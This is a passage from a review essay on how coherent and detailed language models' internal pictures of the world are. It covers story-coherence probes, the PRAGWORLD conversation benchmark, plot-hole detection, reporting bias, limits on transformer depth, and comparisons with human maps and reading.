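| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
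|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |

All six models assigned the critical sentence a lower probability, on average, when it contradicted the story. The probes could usually distinguish the two versions at that point. But only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B rated the incoherent stories at least a point lower than the coherent ones, and every model rated the incoherent stories above the neutral score of 4. Asking a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent didn't help.

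This is the reverse of the result with the missing cake decorations, where models gave too little weight to a contradiction when predicting the next words, although a related model could answer questions about it. Here the contradiction affected the predictions, but the answers mostly didn't reflect it.

### Why the ratings failed

De Langis and colleagues suggest that models may lose access to the information by the end of the story, when they have to give a rating. They note that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best probe result at the end and the clearest difference in ratings. But this is a poor explanation for the pattern across models. Qwen 2.5 72B had the same probe result and a much smaller difference in ratings. Qwen3 8B separated the stories better than Qwen 2.5 72B, although the probe on Qwen3 8B's final activations was only modestly better than chance. A model can also attend to the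 cheeseburger sentence again when it answers, so the information doesn't have to be present at the last word.

To check whether the activations reflect surprise instead of incoherence, they also used a third version of each story that explains the contradiction away. For example, Mary's friend Joan had overheard people talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is now unexpected, at least from Joan's point of view, but it contradicts nothing. Probes that separated coherent from incoherent stories with 80% to 92% accuracy were only 41% to 64% accurate at separating incoherent stories from these explained ones.

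That result suggests the activations contain no robust signal for incoherence as such, but surprise doesn't fully account for it either. Probes that detected surprise should easily have told the explained stories from the coherent ones, in which the cheeseburger is no surprise, but the probes scored between 43% and 54%, about chance. The explained stories may fall between the coherent and incoherent ones, and a probe trained on so few stories could easily miss a small difference.

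The question may have contributed, since a story with one contradiction and an otherwise orderly plot might reasonably get a 5 for overall coherence. The study compares models with people on reading times, not on ratings, so it can't show what a normal rating would be. But a lenient scale can't explain why Qwen 2.5 7B made almost no distinction.

Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for example, flagged it as odd that a man who goes for walks also does workouts before and after them. A model that can't distinguish an odd detail from a real contradiction may detect the cheeseburger but misjudge how much it matters.

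### Settings and traits

In some stories, an event contradicts the setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert. In the others, like Mary's, a character acts against an established trait. De Langis and colleagues found that models responded more strongly when an event contradicted the setting. They suggest that models rely on general knowledge, since any model has learned in training that deserts are dry but can learn only from the story that Mary is a vegetarian.

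The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the difference is weak. Part of it comes from perplexity, a per-token measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For Llama 3.1 70B, a violated setting raised the perplexity of the critical sentence from 16.0 to 31.3, and a violated trait raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. The first increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity roughly doubled in both cases. Across the six models, on the original 18 pairs, perplexity rose by an average factor of 1.9 for settings and 1.8 for traits. Ratios are the better comparison because perplexity is an exponential measure and the sentences about settings were less probable to begin with.

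The probes separated the stories better when an event violated the setting than when it violated a character's trait, but there were only 10 setting pairs and 15 trait pairs. Knowing that a cheeseburger isn't vegetarian also takes general knowledge, so the two kinds of violation differ less than the explanation implies.

People showed no comparable difference, according to the study. They took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the critical sentence in stories about settings and 1,914 in stories about traits. But these averages combine coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't measure how much each kind of contradiction slows people down. That is the relevant comparison, and the researchers had too little data to test it.

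### Small changes to a conversation

Another test of a model's picture of a situation is to change one detail and see whether the answer changes when it should. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) does this with two-person conversations, each followed by a yes-or-no question. For example, someone asks whether Bob left oranges in the garage, and Bob replies that he left the watermelons there. Changing "watermelons" to "oranges" reverses the correct answer. Other edits negate a statement, swap two objects, change a number, replace "all" with "some" or "and" with "or", or add something that goes against common sense.

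The main measure, robust accuracy, counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers correctly for the original and every altered version. Among GPT-3.5 and nine open models with up to 16 billion weights, the best score on the hand-written set was 49%. The extended version, *PragWorld* (2025), adds larger models, including the two that were nearly perfect at locating objects.

| Model | Original | Altered, answer changes | Altered, answer stays the same | Robust accuracy |
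|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 72% | 69% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 75% | 70% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79% | 78% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 81% | 79% | 61% |

The models' pictures of these conversations seem less brittle than Vashistha and colleagues conclude, judging by the paper's own figures. The models did about as well after an edit as before it, and no worse when the edit changed the answer, so they usually took the new detail into account. Robust accuracy is low largely because one error makes a whole group count as wrong, and the hand-written set has about four altered versions per original. If Llama 3.3's errors were independent, its robust accuracy would be only about 34%. The actual figure is higher, so the errors must be concentrated in particular conversations or questions.

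Many of GPT-3.5's errors came from a single type of question, such as whether Lucas is sure where the apples are. It answered "no" to all 90 questions of this type, although the right answer was "yes" for 57. Those 57 make up 39% of its errors on the hand-written set. The larger models also answered "no" too often. Llama 3.3 got 93% of questions right when the correct answer was "no" and 71% when it was "yes".

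In a separate test of what the conversations mentioned, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B got about 85% right, so they could recall most of the details. Some of the difficulty came from working out what one speaker knew, or from conventions such as taking "some" to mean "not all". The benchmark has no human scores, and people might well disagree about some of those answers.

### Locating an object and noticing a contradiction

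The clearest comparison between the two abilities comes from a test of plot holes. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, took short stories, mostly fairy tales and legends, and used OpenAI models to contradict a fact from the beginning later in the text. People then checked that each contradiction was real. Half of the 414 stories had a plot hole and half were the originals. Nine English students judged 50 of them, with three judgements per story, and were right 76% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B got 57%, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people at 76%. (Newer models have replaced all of these, and may do much better.)

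Llama 3.3 was therefore much better than people at locating objects and much worse at detecting plot holes. The two studies used different people and conditions, but this reversal is hard to explain if both tasks measure a single ability.

People mostly overlooked details, while models misread characters' motives, miscounted the surviving characters, or treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o1 scored 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest.

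Length explains part of the gap, since the plot-hole stories averaged 731 words. On stories averaging 2,703 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. But length matters much less when a question names the object, because the model can go straight to the sentences that mention it. A question about plot holes doesn't indicate where to look. A story of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs of sentences that might conflict, and the reader must also decide whether a conflict is a mistake, a lie or a character changing her mind.

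The results also depend on how the models are tested. In the tidying stories, the wrong continuation of an implicit question contradicts the story, because Nora can't take the letter from the bag if it is in the drawer. Models passed that test by giving the contradiction a lower probability, and most did the same with Mary's cheeseburger. In both cases, the researchers had already chosen the sentence to measure. The models did much worse when they had to find the problem themselves and judge whether it mattered. Some of the difference in results therefore comes from the gap between registering a contradiction and reporting it, and a study that used probabilities for objects and ratings for plots would exaggerate the difference between the two.

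*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) avoided that problem by using the same stories and method for different questions. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to two possible endings for sentences about the story. OLMo 2 13B, one of the models also given the tidying stories, generally favoured the correct ending for where the object was at the start and the end, and for who had moved it. But it did poorly on who had put the object in its first location, and tended to favour the person who moved it later.

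When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model also wrongly favoured the garage, although she had just put the wine in the fridge herself. Rivière and colleagues attribute this partly to the word "thinks", which pushed the model towards predicting a mistaken belief even when the character knew the truth. Differences in length or in the form of the answer can't explain these errors. The model located the wine correctly, but its predictions about the people didn't fit the events that had put the wine there.

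## Why the models are coarse, and how human knowledge compares

Researchers have proposed that a language model's picture of the world may be patchy because of the text it learns from, the training objective, the network's design, the resources needed to represent detail, or how the model uses what it represents. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same error.

### What the text records

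Much of what a model can learn about dates and places comes from which words occur near one another. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) works out what static word embeddings should look like if counts of how often words occur together follow a simple rule. The rule for month names is that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, so March is associated with April about as strongly as September is with October. Counts from Wikipedia roughly follow this rule.

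They proved that each month's list of numbers is then a combination of waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle a year, the next completes two, and so on. If the association fades exponentially as the gap grows, the strength of the wave with $n$ cycles is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}, \qquad k_n = \pi n$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how far the association reaches, on a scale where a year has a length of 2. If it reaches two months, $\sigma$ is 1/3, and the wave with two cycles a year is 62% as strong as the yearly one. The wave with six cycles is 23% as strong. The slow, strong waves separate summer from winter, but telling June from July depends more on the faster, weaker ones.

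Maps show a similar pattern. The strongest components of word vectors and of language models' activations change gradually from one side of the 48 contiguous American states to the other. Weaker components slowly add detail. According to the researchers' formula, halving a probe's squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and about four times as many for a map.

The large-scale structure is also hard to destroy. Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, and the months still formed a circle in the right order when placed using the remaining counts. They left out "May" because it is also a verb. Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the seasons to replace the missing counts. A fine detail, such as which of two villages is farther north, probably has far fewer words to support it.

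This theory only partly explains why probes place cities roughly right but recover little about their position within a country. If association depended on distance alone, the map would be blurred everywhere, regardless of borders. Shared languages and governments presumably account for the rest. Another limitation is that the proofs are about static embeddings, whereas a language model can use the surrounding sentence to work out which "May" the writer means.

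Text also has a reporting bias towards the unusual, which Kauf and colleagues suggested as a reason for errors about likely and unlikely events. The evidence is more direct for colour. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so green bananas are overrepresented in text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' errors about the colours of objects correlated with this bias, and that training on images as well as text reduced the problem without removing it. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), every model's answers matched the frequencies in Wikipedia better than they matched colour data that the researchers treated as unbiased, and larger models did no better.

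But the bias seems to weaken in much larger models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 on the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone, so a model can evidently infer some of what people don't bother to write. Missing information also can't be the only cause of coarseness, because the random-walk taxi network was trained on plenty of routes through every part of Manhattan and still lost track of its position.

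### Training rewards the prediction, however the network makes it

Training scores only the predictions, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same score, even if one has a consistent street map and the other has thousands of local rules.

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul make a similar point about compression in *From task structures to world models* (2023). A network is too small to memorise its training text, so it has to compress the text, and a compact model of the world the text describes would be a very good way to do that. But they point out that there are many ways to compress the same text, and many of them only approximate its statistical patterns.

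The taxi networks provide the best evidence. Those trained on efficient routes almost always chose legal turns, but their routes implied an impossible map. Systems that don't predict text can have the same problem. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a system that learned to play a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks. It apparently relied on pixel arrangements specific to that version of the game, without a general concept of a paddle or a ball.

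The main objection is that accurate prediction may leave a network less freedom than this suggests. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as the topic or the writer's mood, generate both the context and the next word. They prove that next-token training then leads to activations of roughly this form:

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

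Here $f(x)$ is the model's list of activations for the context $x$, each $c_i$ is one possible combination of concepts, and $A$ and $b$ are fixed. A linear formula would therefore relate the activations to how probable each combination is given the text. The researchers report results consistent with this from Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

The proof requires ideal conditions, in which the model matches the true probabilities of the next word, and the context and next word together almost determine the concepts. Even then, the formula doesn't guarantee that all the detail survives. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 activations per token, so $A$ may merge many of the combinations.

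The theorem is compatible with the taxi results. A network whose probabilities were exactly right after every possible route would have to treat routes to the same corner alike, and its map would be consistent. Real training only gets the probabilities close to right, and only on the routes in the data. A network can be wrong about all the other routes with very little effect on its training loss.

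### A fixed number of layers

Some errors may occur because a network has too few steps to apply the rules it has learned. A transformer processes the tokens of a text in parallel, and its number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another before producing the next token.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves a formal version of this for transformers that store each number with a precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that enough parallel processors could solve in a constant number of steps.

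Following five cups through a series of shuffles is the formal version of the cups-and-balls game, according to *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025). It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the five cups through sequences of every length in a single pass, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class (*The Lagrangian Brain*, 2026). Most computer scientists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

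*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) tested the prediction by measuring how many layers a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on shuffles of five objects. The number rose with sequence length, even for Mamba and S4, which carry a state forward from token to token and might seem to avoid the problem. But the networks also needed more layers as sequences grew for a puzzle within TC⁰. Either transformers can't compute everything in TC⁰, or training doesn't reliably find solutions that exist.

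The theorem is a weak explanation of the errors in short texts. It concerns sequences of unlimited length, and the number of layers a network needs can grow very slowly as the sequence gets longer. A network that combines changes in pairs could handle twelve operations in four layers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and still got many of the boxes wrong. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists other ways transformers get around the limit. For example, they can look back at earlier text when a question comes, or store each object's location separately so that a change to one doesn't affect the others.

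Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer that can write as much as it needs can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, by recording the machine's state in the text as it goes. This makes the text longer and requires more computation. Another approach is to run the same layers repeatedly. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that such a network can follow any system with a limited number of states, such as a street map, if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

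Network depth therefore matters most when a model has to track a long chain of changes without writing out intermediate steps. It does little to explain why the model's map of the world is coarse, since a city's location doesn't change as the model reads.

### Detail that isn't worth its cost

Yildirim and Paul propose that a model represents the structure of the world only in as much detail as its tasks require. Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can perform a wide range of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents. It has worldly knowledge if it gets its answers from a world model, which they define as an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of real things and processes.

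Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with two questions for GPT-4. The model correctly answered in all ten attempts that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. When the question used the words "sphere" and "cube" instead, it chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten attempts. A person who pictured the objects would give the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 was comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. This is a single example from 2023, and newer models probably get it right.

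They argue that a coarse world model is enough for most purposes. Predicting whether spilled water will run left or right takes a much rougher simulation than predicting its exact path. A finer simulation takes more computation, so a network should develop one only where its training tasks often require it. Rare details also have little effect on the training loss. In a hypothetical example, a fact about a small town matters for one token in 100,000, and knowing it raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. This lowers the average loss by about 0.00002. A rule that raises the probability of the right token from 0.50 to 0.51 for one token in 100 lowers it by about 0.0002, nine times as much.

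Several of the earlier results fit this proposal. The beaker models tracked empty beakers better than exact amounts, and the best taxi map came from a network trained on random walks, which required it to continue a route from any corner.

Neither result tests the proposal properly. The random walks also gave the network more examples of unusual routes, so the better map could come from better data rather than a trade-off. More generally, Yildirim and Paul describe the trade-off as implicit, and nobody has measured what resources a detailed world model requires or how much it improves the network's performance on its tasks. Without these measurements, the proposal can explain almost any level of detail after the fact. A convincing experiment would keep the facts in the training text the same, vary only how often the next token depends on them, and check whether the representation becomes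 finer.

Yildirim and Paul cite research by Abdou and colleagues in which the similarities between colours in a language model correlated at only about 0.2 with human colour perception. They find this telling because colour has a simple structure and people write about it often. It isn't clear why such a simple and useful structure would not be worth representing well, although they expect larger models to match human perception better.

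### Information that stays unused

A model may also have a fairly good picture of the world but behave as if that picture were coarse. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

They tested this with small worlds that could not have been in any model's training data. A program places 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and takes a random walk, moving from one word to a neighbouring word at each step. The model receives only the sequence of words. Earlier work had found that the activations for neighbouring words gradually become more alike, until they reflect the layout of the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this for three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and for OLMo 2 13B.

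After the walk, the prompt gave the model several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The models got about 40% right on this grid. For rules that moved only one square, that is barely above the 33% a model could get by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one during the walk. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right. So these models could learn the rule, and much of the difficulty was in using the layout they had extracted from the walk.

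However, when the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, where the model had to use the grid's layout, their activations reflected it less accurately than they had during the walk. Some of the failure may therefore come from losing the layout rather than from failing to use it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models in the study were almost perfect when the prompt stated the layout. (Newer models have since replaced all of these.)

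In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that examples can get a model to use such a representation. Before the real problem, they gave models up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, rule and answer. Every demonstration arranged the words differently, so a model couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose on all five types of grid for all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested.

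A probe predicted which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, even though the models got more answers wrong without them. Demonstrations changed where in the activations the layout appeared and how much the answer depended on it. Erasing the layout reduced the probability of the right answer more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations.

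Matsutani and colleagues warn that better use of the layout is only one reason for the higher accuracy. The models may also learn shortcuts from the demonstrations, such as ruling out words that can't be the answer. Even with demonstrations, the models only partly used the layout.

A model may fail to act on something that a probe reads easily because it doesn't use the information, but this can't explain cases where the probe itself finds little, such as Llama-2's poor timeline within each century. The word "encoded" can also mislead, because information that a probe can extract may be in a form the model has never learned to read. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples to extract the layout, but the network's later layers have had no such training for this particular grid.

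### People's maps, explanations and reading

People learn about the world by seeing, touching and moving through it, and they can check what they read against what they observe. Their knowledge is still approximate, often in ways similar to a language model's.

In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tended to think San Diego, California, is west of Reno, Nevada, although Reno is more than two degrees of longitude farther west. Since most of California is west of Nevada, people apparently worked out the positions of the cities from the positions of the states. The probes that read Llama-2's map do something similar when they place a city mostly by its country.

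Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. They had mistaken a rough idea of what each device does for knowledge of its mechanism. The effect was much weaker for procedures such as baking cookies, where people have a better sense of whether they know the steps.

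Human reading is approximate too. In a 2002 review, Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argued that people often settle for a "good-enough" interpretation of a sentence. After reading a sentence like "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", many people correctly say that the baby played in the crib but also say that Anna dressed the baby. The grammar doesn't allow both, so their understanding of even this short text is inconsistent.

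Some of this coarseness is useful. Yildirim and Paul describe research by Ho and colleagues in which people planning a route through a maze appeared to represent only some of its walls. A wall far from any sensible route doesn't affect the plan, so leaving it out saves effort.

### Degree or kind

One view is that people and language models differ only in degree. Both compress what they learn, and both fall back on regions and routines when they lack detail. Andreas also treats world models as a matter of degree, ordering them from maps to orreries to simulators. On this view, a language model's picture of the world should improve with more weights, better data and access to images, and there is some evidence for each.

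Better testing has also shrunk apparent differences in kind between models and people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which "holds" must agree with "man". Versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" but fell below chance with them, while people generally did better. This suggested that the models didn't grasp the grammar. Lampinen then tested a larger model, Chinchilla, after giving it two example sentences, much as experimenters give people instructions. The 7-billion-weight version did at least as well as people.

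Lappin leans towards the view that models and people differ in kind, arguing that models can match or exceed human scores while processing information differently. In one of the experiments he reviews, people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded after seeing a picture. The picture drew the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale but had little effect on people's. He suggests that people filter out irrelevant information because their memory is limited, while models retain it and it affects their answers. Models also do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the test resembles their training data, but much worse when it doesn't, which he takes as a sign of pattern recognition. Most of his comparisons concern language, so they are only indirect evidence about knowledge of the world.

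The sphere and cube example is stronger evidence. People who misplace Reno have lost detail, but they still reason consistently from the structure they kept. GPT-4 reversed its answer when only the wording changed, which suggests that its answer didn't come from a picture of the objects at all. Wording also misleads people, as the sentence about Anna shows, but someone holding a ball and a box can test which one balances.

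Yildirim and Paul take a position between the two views. They treat instrumental and worldly knowledge as different kinds, but think a language model's instrumental knowledge can include some worldly knowledge, more in some subjects than in others. They take Othello-GPT to show that this is possible. They doubt the result extends easily to ordinary language, because the network was trained on a huge number of games from a very small world, and each square had its own token.

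A more practical difference may be that people can usually add detail when a task requires it. Someone who guesses that spilled water will run to the left can look again and work out whether it will reach the rug. Models can add detail to some extent by reasoning in writing, and the demonstrations with grids helped them use a layout they already had. But GPT-5 failed on the grids even with no limit on how much it could write.
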